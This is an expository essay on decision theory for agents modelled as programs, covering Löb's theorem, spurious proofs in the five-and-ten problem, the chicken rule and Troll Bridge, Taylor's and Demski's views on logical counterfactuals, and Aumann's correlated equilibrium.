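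Both sides of the dispute can describe this run. In the observer's view, `world()` was always a program that returns 1,000,000, and `agent()` arrived at that fact. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* made a similar point when he wrote that by proving the implication and then returning 1, you in effect conclude that the million was a valid result all along. He thought you can make decisions only because you can't see everything that follows from your axioms.

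In the decision view, `world()` returns 1,000,000 because the last line of `agent()` picks the highest utility. If you change "highest" to "lowest", `agent()` returns 2 and `world()` returns 1,000. We can run both versions of the program, so comparing them doesn't require imagining that a fixed program gives a different output.

Nesov's explanation fits both descriptions. The program normally can't infer whether a sentence such as "agent() = 1" is true before it acts, but it settles whether the sentence is true by acting. During its search, it proves two conditionals, one of which is about an act it doesn't perform, but it never proves "agent() = 1" itself. It then returns a number. This is more than finding out which world is actual, since one of the two conditionals describes a world that isn't actual.

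However, only someone outside the program can compare "highest" with "lowest". As Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), when we consider plugging different agents into a problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and making that division is most of the difficulty. `agent()` can't plug in a different version of itself. It has only the conditionals, and the truth of a conditional about an act it doesn't perform guarantees nothing about what that act would have led to.

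A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example in which `world()` returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and `agent()` consults an adviser instead of looking for proofs. The adviser asserts "if agent() = 1 then world() = 1" and "if agent() = 2 then world() = 5", so the program returns 2 and gets 5. Both assertions are true, the first because the program didn't return 1. An adviser who never says anything false can therefore still leave the program with 995 less than it could have had. Relying on proofs instead of true assertions appears to prevent this, because the program would also find the ordinary proof that action 1 yields 1,000. But some proofs can mislead the program in the same way as the adviser's assertions.

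### Löb's theorem

Arithmetic can encode facts about proofs, so a theory like Peano arithmetic can contain the sentence "*P* is provable in this theory". Logicians write it □*P*. You might expect the theory to prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" for every sentence *P*, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory can't do this. If it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*" for some *P*, then it proves *P* as well. In symbols,

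$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result when *P* is "0 = 1". A theory that proved its own consistency would prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *P*" is provable too. So is "*L* is provable", because the theory can check a proof of *L*. Together these show that *P* is provable. We are assuming that *P* holds if it is provable, so *P* holds. This shows that if *L* is provable, then *P*. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so we have proved *L*. *L* is therefore provable, and *P* follows.

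### Taking $5 because $10 would be worth nothing

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. *Embedded Agency* gives a version with two programs, an agent *A* and a universe *U*, that have each other's code. *U* outputs whatever *A* outputs. *A* spends a long time looking for a proof that taking 5 leads to utility *x* and taking 10 leads to utility *y*, for some *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

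Surprisingly, such a proof can exist. Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof that 5 is better than 10, and the agent takes 5.
2. The universe outputs 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. *A* = 10 is false, so the second half of *P* is true as a material conditional.
4. So if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because they use nothing except the two programs' code.
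5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of *P* and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It shows that taking the $10 leads to nothing, but only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. No step is mistaken and *P* is true. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent would only find more confirmation. The mistaken hypothesis in *FixDT* survived in a similar way, because the program's behaviour removed the evidence against it.

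People seem to manage better. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it odd to be asked what would happen if she took the $5, and may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm because her answer is about the option she was right to reject, whereas the agent in this example draws an absurd conclusion about the option it should have taken.

One reader's post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, suggests that the argument relies on an ambiguity. Löb's theorem concerns whether *P* is provable in the theory, but what the agent does depends on whether its particular search finds a proof of *P*. A search with no limit eventually finds any proof there is, but it never gives up, so the agent never takes the default. The agent then either takes $5 or runs forever. According to the post, its failure to take $10 isn't very strange, because it was built so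 that it never can.

That seems right for an unlimited search. With a limited search, the program might actually take the default, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies directly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources and uses it to study programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. So limiting the search doesn't by itself remove the problem, though the search must be long enough to reach the proof for the problem to arise.

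### Which details of the search matter

The agent above treats its options unequally, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Suppose it instead looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, then takes the action with the better outcome. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since a proof of a few lines can show that taking the $5 leads to getting $5 and taking the $10 leads to getting $10.

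This protection depends on the universe being easy to predict. We can replace the universe with a program that provably gives the same output but takes much longer to analyse. The ordinary proof then gets longer, but the spurious one hardly changes, because it doesn't need to work out what taking 10 would lead to. If the program is hard enough to analyse, the spurious proof becomes the shorter one.

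Slepnev's program of 2010 is better protected, because it checks every proof up to the limit before acting. If it proved both that 10 leads to 0 and that 10 leads to 10, it could also prove that 10 leads to a billion, and would take the 10. But the limit has to be high enough to include the ordinary proof, and a programmer can't tell from `world()` how high that is.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, built an explicit example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). The example separates the program that finds proofs, *Q*, from the agent that acts on them. Action 1 is worth 5 and any other action is worth 10. The agent checks the proof *Q* gives it and, if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. *Q* goes through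 all possible proofs but stops only at a proof of the sentence "action 1 leads to 5, and not taking action 1 leads to at most 5".

If that sentence is provable, *Q* finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, so *Q* returns a valid proof and the agent gets 5. Nesov commented that *Q* differs from a normal proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that such a module could lead you to do anything at all. Checking the proof wouldn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

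cousin_it describes a programmer who reasonably decides to look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs. If working out the better option takes a long computation, this programmer may have built something like *Q* by accident. If that computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent could take the correct action because of a spurious proof, and an observer would notice nothing wrong.

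*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent can still go wrong in the five-and-ten problem when it is uncertain about itself, as any real agent would be, since a hardware fault could make it do something else. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can go wrong within that 95%. Another proposal is to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no act is impossible. Slepnev objects to this using Newcomb's problem, where two copies of the agent run. If each copy has its own source of randomness, the agent learns nothing about the prediction from two-boxing at random, and it ends up reasoning much like a causal decision theorist. If the copies share one source, whoever set this up has already told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to infer from the code.

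### Playing chicken

Every spurious proof about an act relies on the fact that the agent doesn't perform it. Nesov's remedy was to have the agent immediately perform any act that it proves it won't perform. People call this playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses this rule in an agent that needs no limit on proof length. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a theory *S* proves a sentence, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of that sentence in *S* would stop. The agent *A* then takes three steps.

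1. If *S* proves that *A* ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a*.
2. For every action *a*, find a utility *u* such that *S* proves "if *A* = *a* then *U* = *u*". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that *S* proves "if *A* = 1 then *U* = 1,000,000" and "if *A* = 2 then *U* = 1,000". As before, this follows from the text of *U* alone.

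The second lemma is that if *S* is sound (everything it proves is true), it proves no other utilities for these actions. Suppose *S* also proved "if *A* = 1 then *U* = 42". Together with the first lemma, that would prove *A* ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, so *S* would have proved something false. The same reasoning applies to action 2. So the agent finds one utility for each action, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and takes one box.

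Slepnev first wrote that a second utility would make *S* inconsistent, but a reader corrected him. For the action that the agent checks first, *S* would contradict itself, because it can verify that it has proved *A* ≠ *a* and infer that the agent returns *a*. To reach the same conclusion about the second action, *S* would have to prove that it had *not* proved the corresponding sentence about the first. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so *S* would be proving its own consistency, which a consistent theory can't do. For the second action, then, *S* would prove something false about the agent without contradicting itself.

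The chicken rule stops the argument in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose again that *P* is provable, so that *S* proves taking 10 leads to 0. *S* also proves that taking 10 leads to 10, and therefore that the agent doesn't take 10. Under the rule, the agent now takes 10 (unless *S* has also proved that it doesn't take 5, and the agent checks that first). If it takes 10 and gets 10, *P* is false. So we can no longer show that *P* is true if it is provable, and we can't use Löb's theorem to prove *P*.

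One reader asked why anybody needs such an agent, when a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev answered that his agent works for many different universes. In each, it returns whichever action *S* proves to be best, if there is such a proof in *S*. This gives "best" a definite meaning for a deterministic agent, though only relative to *S*. The agent works for the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs, but Slepnev had no good general solution for players that differ. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates the agent into provability logic, which has its own rules for reasoning about □.

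If *S* is sound, the agent never returns an action in step 1. That step is in the program only to limit what *S* can prove. In particular, *S* can't prove that *A* = 1, since it would then also prove *A* ≠ 2, and the agent would return 2.

Readers found this puzzling, because Slepnev had just proved that *A* = 1. One argued that any theory capable of following his proof must be unsound. The proof doesn't work inside *S* because it assumes that *S* is sound, which *S* can't prove. A stronger theory can prove what the agent will do. If *S* is Peano arithmetic, ordinary set theory is probably enough. If the agent used set theory as its *S*, it would again be unable to prove its act, and we would need a still stronger theory.

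Under the weak thesis about deliberation and prediction, a deliberator can't be certain what she will do while she is still choosing. Slepnev's agent is similar, but because of how he built it. He describes determinism as just out of the theory's reach. The method works only while the agent can't prove which action it will take, so it can't first find that out and then compare the alternatives.

### Troll Bridge

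Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem, now known as Troll Bridge, in which following the chicken rule makes an agent worse off. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The rule applies only if the agent's theory has proved that the agent doesn't cross. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth −10.

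If *S* is sound, the chicken rule never applies and the bridge is safe. A one-line program that always returns "cross" has no chicken rule and gets 10. But let *P* be the sentence "if *A* crosses, then *U* = −10".

1. Suppose *S* proves *P*, and suppose *A* crosses.
2. From the text of the problem, *S* also proves that staying leads to 0. An agent that compared −10 with 0 would have stayed, so *A* didn't cross because of the comparison in step 3 of its program.
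3. If *S* had also proved some better result for crossing, it would have proved two results for the same act, and so that *A* doesn't cross. That triggers the chicken rule.
4. Either way, *A* crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge, and *U* = −10.
5. So if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true, and *S* can follow this reasoning.
6. By Löb's theorem, *S* proves *P*.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays where it is.

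The agent's refusal to cross is partly defensible. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that its own theory is sound. But the agent also proves that crossing leads to an explosion, which is a stronger claim than being unable to rule one out.

The difference matters more for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and compares expected utilities. Its chicken rule is to cross if it assigns crossing a probability of 0, which also keeps it from dividing by 0 when it calculates the expected utility of crossing. An agent that thought there was one chance in a million of crossing for the bad reason should value crossing at about 9.99998. Yet almost the same argument still works, and the agent becomes certain that crossing is worth −10. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10,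 the agent would still refuse to cross. Demski thinks an agent that learns from experience could cross without trouble for a long time and then stop when it found the proof.

Moving from proofs to probabilities does help with Löb's theorem in some settings. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. It reports that the theorem seriously obstructed earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion, and it gives basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Troll Bridge shows that probabilities aren't enough if the agent still has to respect every proof it finds.

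Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. She thinks that only weak players expose their queens and that a weak player would bungle the next three moves, so she concludes that she would probably bungle them if she exposed hers. She decides against the move because she treats making it as evidence that she is a weak player.

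An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer that something had gone wrong with its theory and to expect an explosion. The agent draws the same inference about an act it is still considering. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what else would be true, as if it had seen itself cross. Evidential decision theory treats acts in the same way, and Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, with a fault in the agent's logic in place of the lesion.

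This counts against the observer's view as a guide to building agents. The agent on the bank treats its own act as one more piece of evidence about the world, and its inferences are valid, yet it misses out on the 10 that a much simpler program would collect. Dropping the chicken rule wouldn't help, because that would let the spurious proofs back in. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that what an agent expects from an act should equal what it would expect on learning of the act, since otherwise somebody could offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he also calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning", because agents that follow this advice do silly things there.

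## What would have happened if the program had acted differently?

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is "A". It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed before acting, and the simulation returns X. But the robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y, and it wants to stay consistent with its earlier self. If it could have taken Y, there is a possible world in which it does. The laws of physics are the same in that world and the robot still runs A, so A returns Y there.

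Suppose program A returns X on given observations. A world in which it returned Y on the same observations would contain a contradiction, because anyone there who calculated A's output would get X. A would therefore return both X and Y. In ordinary logic a contradiction entails every statement, so 2 + 2 = 5 would also be true in that world.

The robot did not have this difficulty before it acted, because it had not yet run the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That comparison fits the robot before it acts, but afterwards the robot is more like a mathematician who has seen the proof. For example, Fermat's last theorem was proved in the 1990s.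 If it were false, you would still expect 2 + 2 to be 4, but some particular numbers would have to form a counterexample, and every candidate fails when you do the arithmetic.

### The order of inference

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. But even a narrow question can have two answers. In the 2018 exchange, a commenter assumed that 1 + 1 = 3 and derived that 2 is 3 by one route and 4 by another. We can do the same with A in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs A to make its prediction and A in fact takes one box. We start by assuming that A takes both boxes.

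- If you apply the assumption to the predictor's run first, the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves box B empty. The robot gets $1,000.
- If you trace the code first, the predictor's run returns "one box" and box B is full. You then apply the assumption to the robot's own act, and it gets $1,001,000.

One order gives the functional decision theorist's answer, and the other gives the causal decision theorist's. Reaching the causal answer this way requires knowing what A returns, so someone who had never traced A could only have reached the functional one.

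A commenter on Taylor's post described two ways of coping with such conflicts, using the example "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". You can add "the vase is not broken" to everything you know and reason in a logic that tolerates contradictions. Or you can delete "the vase is broken", along with whatever implies it, and then reason normally. Judea Pearl's causal models work the second way. This method requires someone to decide what to delete, which the commenter was happy to treat as a design choice. With A, however, that choice determines whether box B is full. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the same problem, asking which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving a different output and how the violation would affect other algorithms.

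*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where an act's real consequences do not have shorter proofs than its absurd ones, so proof length is not a reliable way to tell them apart. The argument in that case starts from the assumption that the agent performs an act. It follows that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded, and therefore that the statement it was trying to prove is true. This is valid, but it reasons backwards from the act to its cause. The "do" operation in causal models rules out such backward reasoning, but logic has no good equivalent of it yet.

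Philosophers have tried to give a better account of "if". On the accounts that go back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true when its second part holds in the nearest worlds where its "if" part does. If there are no such worlds, it counts as true by default, so "had A returned Y, the robot would have been rich" and "had A returned Y, it would have been poor" are both true. Other philosophers add impossible worlds to tell such sentences apart, but they have to give up the rule that "if B, then C" is true whenever B entails C. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) draws on both traditions. A logic of this sort can stop everything from following from "A returns Y", but it is less clear that logic alone could determine whether the predictor's run should change along with the robot's.

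### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor's two alternatives are meant to avoid the contradictory world. Under one of them, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain which action it will take, so from its perspective several are possible. It can work out what must follow if it takes X and what must follow if it takes Y, reading each "if" as a material conditional, and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Slepnev's proof-searching program works roughly this way.

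Once the robot knows it took X, it can no longer use its earlier conditionals to work out what would have happened if it had taken Y. Because it didn't take Y, every material conditional that begins "if I take Y" is true, whatever outcome it names.

This makes it hard for one agent to judge another, which Taylor considered the main problem with nonrealism. Suppose `agent`, the program introduced at the beginning, returns 0 and earns 5, when returning 1 pays 10. Someone who has read only the payoff rule can say that `agent` chose badly, because 1 leads to 10 and 0 leads to 5. Someone who has also traced the code knows that `agent` returns 0, so for her "if it returns 1, the game pays nothing" is also true, and the conditionals no longer show that `agent` made a mistake. A commenter replied that this isn't serious relativism, because the agent who knows more is more right. She is more right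 about what `agent` returns, but she can no longer criticise its choice.

An agent of this kind is also vulnerable to spurious proofs, and Taylor accepted that it would probably need the rule of playing chicken, which leads to a bad outcome in Troll Bridge. And it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the coin toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

Abram Demski, who had also been moving away from nonrealism, thought material conditionals were the wrong way to express it. He cited the happy dance problem. Suppose you have an even chance of getting $1,000. If you get it, you may do a happy dance, and the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $100. You think you would dance with probability 0.8. You want to choose a policy before you find out whether you get the money, so you represent each policy as a material conditional and work out how good it would be to learn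 that the conditional is true.

| World | Value | Probability | Given "if money, then dance" | Given "if money, then no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| money, dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| *Expected value* | | | *$400* | *$167* |

Dancing scores higher, even though its only effect is to cost you $100. The conditional "if money, then no dance" rules out the world where you get the money and dance, and that world accounted for most of your probability of having money.

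Taylor replied that an agent considering a dance should already know that it has the money. It then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. But for an agent that knows it has the money, learning "if money, then dance" is the same as learning that it dances. The material conditional makes a difference only to an agent that plans before it knows whether it has the money, and it causes trouble for that agent. Demski preferred to use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic instead of defining them as ratios, as Hájek also recommends. He claimed that such an evidential agent could handle both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge correctly.

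Demski and Taylor also disagreed about whether treating an agent as a function commits you to counterfactuals. Whether agent A dances on the input "money" has an answer even if no money ever arrives, and Demski took this to show that the question is a real counterfactual. Taylor replied that the answer is an ordinary mathematical fact about A, which anyone can check by running A on that input. Demski accepted this for inputs that come from the senses. A logical counterfactual arises only when you suppose that the same program, given the same input, produces a different output.

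### Acting differently means having different code

Taylor's other alternative, policy-dependent source code, starts from the fact that one program can't have two policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was A, its policy would have been different, and so would its code. But then it wouldn't have read "A", assuming it reads its code correctly. On this view, the robot's original question is mistaken because it supposes a different act while keeping everything the robot saw beforehand the same.

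Suppose the different code, B, implements the policy "take Y on reading A, and X on reading B". A robot with this policy runs B, so it reads "B" and takes X. A policy of taking Y on reading "A" may therefore never lead to Y. What happens depends on the whole policy, including the actions it assigns to other code the robot might read.

This breaks an assumption that Taylor calls linear interactive causality, that what you see up to a certain time depends only on what you did before then. Here, what the robot reads about its code depends on what it would do after reading it. This makes analysis harder, but no world on the list is contradictory, because A returns X in all of them and the robot runs A in only some. Spurious proofs also no longer work, because a proof that A returns X doesn't show that the robot can't take Y. If it took Y, it would conclude that it wasn't running A. Taylor had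 been a nonrealist until shortly before she wrote the post, but now found this view more compelling. She thought that no one had worked it out properly, but that no contradiction prevented it.

Demski asked why this was better than keeping the code and imagining a different run of it. If the robot runs B, its programmers must have written B, so something must have led them to do that. Taylor agreed that the differences would go back in time, to different laws, initial conditions or random events, or to a different place for the agent in the world. Her robot is then like a person in a deterministic universe, on the view that a different choice would have required a different past. Some philosophers want to avoid that consequence without letting the laws vary instead. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, examines a theory on which neither the laws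 nor the initial conditions would have been different, and is not convinced by it.

Another commenter pointed out that nothing determines which program B is, because many programs take Y in the robot's situation and differ everywhere else. Taylor conceded this, but she thinks it doesn't matter in most decision problems. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is an easy example, because the opaque box is empty for every program that takes both boxes. In other problems one can assume a certain family of programs, but she agreed that the theoretical difficulty remains.

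Demski's most serious objection is that a world where the agent's code is different may be a very different world. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left always yields a reward of 10 while right yields 5. It should learn to go left. On Taylor's view, to evaluate going right, it has to consider worlds where its program goes right despite this long experience. Those may be strange worlds where right usually yields 100.

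Demski then imagined a series of alternative programs. Program *N* behaves like the agent for at least *N* turns, and after that goes right whenever it has gone right on at most 1/*N* of its turns. Suppose that a tenth of the worlds that would produce such programs are far better than the real one. Then some program with *N* around 10 is likely to be in an excellent world. Whenever the agent has gone left on more than 90% of its turns, this program would go right, so going right looks like a way of turning out to be that program. The real agent goes right until it is back under 90%. With payoffs of 10 for left and 5 for right, it would average about 9.5 a turn and never learn to stop. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

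Taylor answered that if an agent built to maximise utility goes right when left is obviously better, there are three possible explanations: right really is better by the agent's own standards, the agent wants something other than it thought, or it doesn't maximise anything. A logical counterfactual keeps the code fixed, so it requires the first explanation, which she found the hardest to imagine. She seems right about which explanation is most believable. But Demski was asking whether the most believable world is a good guide to what to do, and it is a bad guide if that world is full of money. Taylor herself noticed the similarity to the smoking lesion problem, where an act is also evidence about what sort of agent performs it. Demski came to find her idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail in this way.

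### Could the code change only slightly?

One commenter suggested that in the imagined world the robot runs A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The idea comes from Pearl's twin networks, in which you make two copies of a causal model, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, with the same background conditions. You then change one variable in the second copy and recalculate whatever depends on it. The commenter and some colleagues had extended the method from models with finitely many variables to programs in general.

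Taylor accepted A′ as one version of her proposal, in which the code changes as little as possible. This version addresses the complaint that B could be anything, and it gives Demski's agent no reason to imagine a world where right pays 100. But another commenter noted that nobody had said how the process that produced the robot would differ. Taylor's main reason for changing the code was to have a coherent history, and changing nothing earlier would give that up.

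We also have to decide where to make the change. Suppose a predictor has its own copy of A. If only the robot's copy becomes A′, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If every copy becomes A′, box B is empty. But changing every copy fails if the predictor runs an equivalent program written differently, like Nesov's `agent2()`, because the predictor then has no copy of A to edit. Taylor warned that inserting special cases into the code is often a stupid way to evaluate a counterfactual, and that a troll could punish an agent for it.

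### Expectations that don't come from proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers dropping the search for the correct counterfactual. Counterfactuals might be subjective in the way probabilities are. Probability theory has a few rules, for example that your probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1, but it leaves open how likely you think rain is. The main rule for counterfactuals would be that if you believe an act would lead to some result, and you perform the act, the result should follow. You can test such a belief by acting on it. Almost anything else would be allowed, including two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

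Demski contrasts this with what he calls the inferential theory, in which you treat your own action as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory does. Almost any version of the inferential theory gets Troll Bridge wrong. Demski was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism seemed to combine the two, because he thought they started from very different intuitions.

He rejects both in their pure form. The subjective theory is too permissive because it lets an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, which exposes the agent to the losing bets he describes. He wants the two to agree in situations the agent actually faces, but to be able to differ inside a hypothetical. In Troll Bridge, suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. Now suppose it proved that crossing leads to an explosion. Its conditional expectation would fall,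 but its counterfactual one could stay at 10, and it would cross for that reason and not because of the chicken rule. The troll would then not blow up the bridge. The proof therefore fails, and the two expectations never differ in reality.

This means giving up the rule that whatever "I cross" entails would also happen if I crossed. Philosophers who admit impossible worlds give up the same rule. Demski acknowledged that he had not constructed a theory that does all this.

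### A more sceptical position

By August 2025, Taylor had written an essay on how little metaphysics one can manage with. She rejects causal counterfactuals because they imply violations of physical law, and no observation can tell us what happens when a law of physics fails. Elsewhere she gives the example of a demon who destroys the universe if it finds such a violation. In a lawful universe the demon never acts, so it shouldn't affect anyone's choices, but an agent who imagines a small miracle whenever they consider acting differently would expect the demon to destroy the universe if they did. In the essay, she also rejects logical counterfactuals because they contradict logic.

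Its argument against free will is similar. Given the laws, the inputs and any random events, an agent with a particular physical make-up can do only one thing, so it couldn't have acted differently. Taylor lists some ways to avoid this conclusion and finds them all somewhat dubious. One is to let "could" cover cases where the agent's physical make-up is different, which is close to what she had proposed for source code in 2020.

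This leaves either evidential decision theory or the view that in general there is no fact about which act by a given agent best achieves a goal. Taylor leans towards the second view, because evidential theorists have to add devices such as infinitesimal probabilities to handle acts that are certain not to happen. We can still observe that people who decide in certain ways tend to succeed more in business. But that is a prediction about people, and she doesn't assume it can be turned into advice for the person deciding. She didn't endorse everything in the essay, and added that a very good solution to the problems of decision theory would count against it.

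A commenter objected that Taylor was rejecting something harmless. Counterfactuals might be real but elsewhere, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, or they might be outcomes that were once possible but never happened. They might also be purely hypothetical, which would require no metaphysical commitment. Engineers can plan a moon landing by applying known physical laws to imaginary starting conditions, without supposing that any law fails. Taylor agreed that such reasoning is useful and said she doubted only the metaphysics people attach to it. Her essay does allow one to ask what follows from the same laws and a different initial state, and treats this as a mathematical question.

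The moon landing is an easier case than the robot, because an unbuilt rocket is consistent with the laws of physics, while A returning Y is logically inconsistent. *A useful level distinction* suggests how to extend the reply to such cases. Someone told to imagine that 247 is prime (it is 13 × 19) varies her model of the actual universe rather than picturing an inconsistent one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise calls counterfactual reasoning a conceptual tool. In its view, evidential decision theory changes the actual world a great deal to build its hypothetical ones, causal decision theory changes it as little as possible, and functional decision theory is in between. It holds that we should prefer whichever theory gets the most utility.

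A person's model also depends on what she has learned. In a case from *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, two people each choose A or B. Each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice as her. Someone told the first treats the other's choice as fixed, while someone told the second expects it to change with her own. Both people choose A either way, so the difference between the two counterfactuals comes from what they know.

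### Which of these is closest to the observer's view?

Shminux would probably welcome that example, because he also locates possible worlds in the observer's mind. Policy-dependent source code also resembles his method in that every world on the list is coherent, and the worlds differ in what kind of agent they contain. It answers a question he left open in 2018, about what else is true in the world where you do something you don't in fact do. In that world, you have different code and a history that explains it. But Taylor proposed policy-dependent source code as a way to compare policies, and she wanted to keep some counterfactuals real.

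Counterfactual nonrealism is closer to shminux's view, since it shares his claim that before you act there is only uncertainty about which act you will take. But Taylor's agent uses that uncertainty to work out a conditional for each act, and then selects an act.

Taylor's 2025 essay is closer still, and refers readers to shminux's post for a related analysis. It is also more consistent than the post, because shminux claimed that his way of thinking leads to better decisions and Taylor makes no such claim. She can say that programs of one kind usually earn more than programs of another, and a programmer who has to fill in the body of `agent` would presumably write the kind that earns more. But the programmer's brain is also a deterministic system, or nearly so, and on the essay's view there may be no fact about which program would be best to write.

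## Can game theory treat a player's own move as a fact about the world?

Economists have long had a formal theory that describes decision makers from the outside. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) models a game as a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player does, including the player who is deciding. Her own move is a fact she has information about, like the other players' moves. This is close to how shminux describes a decision.

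Aumann was answering a criticism of game theory. On the Bayesian view, a player can put a probability on anything she is uncertain about, including other people's moves. She can then pick whatever move is best given her probabilities, and it isn't obvious why that should be her part in a Nash equilibrium. Aumann argues that players who reason this way reach an equilibrium anyway, though of a more general kind.

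### A game of Chicken

Two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed towards each other. Each can yield or dare. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. If Ann hears "dare", she knows that Bob heard "yield", so daring gets her 7 and yielding would get her 6. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word, so yielding gets her an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring would get her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Ann therefore does best to follow the referee as long as Bob does, and the same is true for Bob.

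This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that no player who learns her own part would gain by departing from it while the others keep to theirs. Write *p(j, k)* for the probability that Ann's part is *j* and Bob's is *k*, and *h(j, k)* for her payoff. Her half of the condition is that, for every part *j* and every alternative *q*,

$$\sum_{k} p(j,k)\,\big[h(j,k) - h(q,k)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

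Each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver gets 7 and the other gets 2, and in the third they randomise independently and expect 4⅔ each. No lottery over those three gives both drivers 5.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's model doesn't need a referee. It consists of a set of states, each player's prior probability distribution over them, a grouping for each player of the states she can't tell apart, and a rule that gives each player's move in each state. A player always knows her own move, so it is the same in any states she can't tell apart. The Chicken example has three states, and Ann can't distinguish the two in which she yields.

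A player is rational at a state if her move gives her at least as high an expected payoff, given her information, as any other move would. The theorem is that if the players share a prior and every player is rational at every state, then the distribution of their moves is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium comes from some model of this kind. Requiring rationality at every state amounts to making it common knowledge, which means that everybody knows that everybody is rational, everybody knows that everybody knows this, and so on.

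The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. Rationality gives one comparison for each group of states that a player can't tell apart. If you multiply each comparison by the probability of its group and add the results, you get the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

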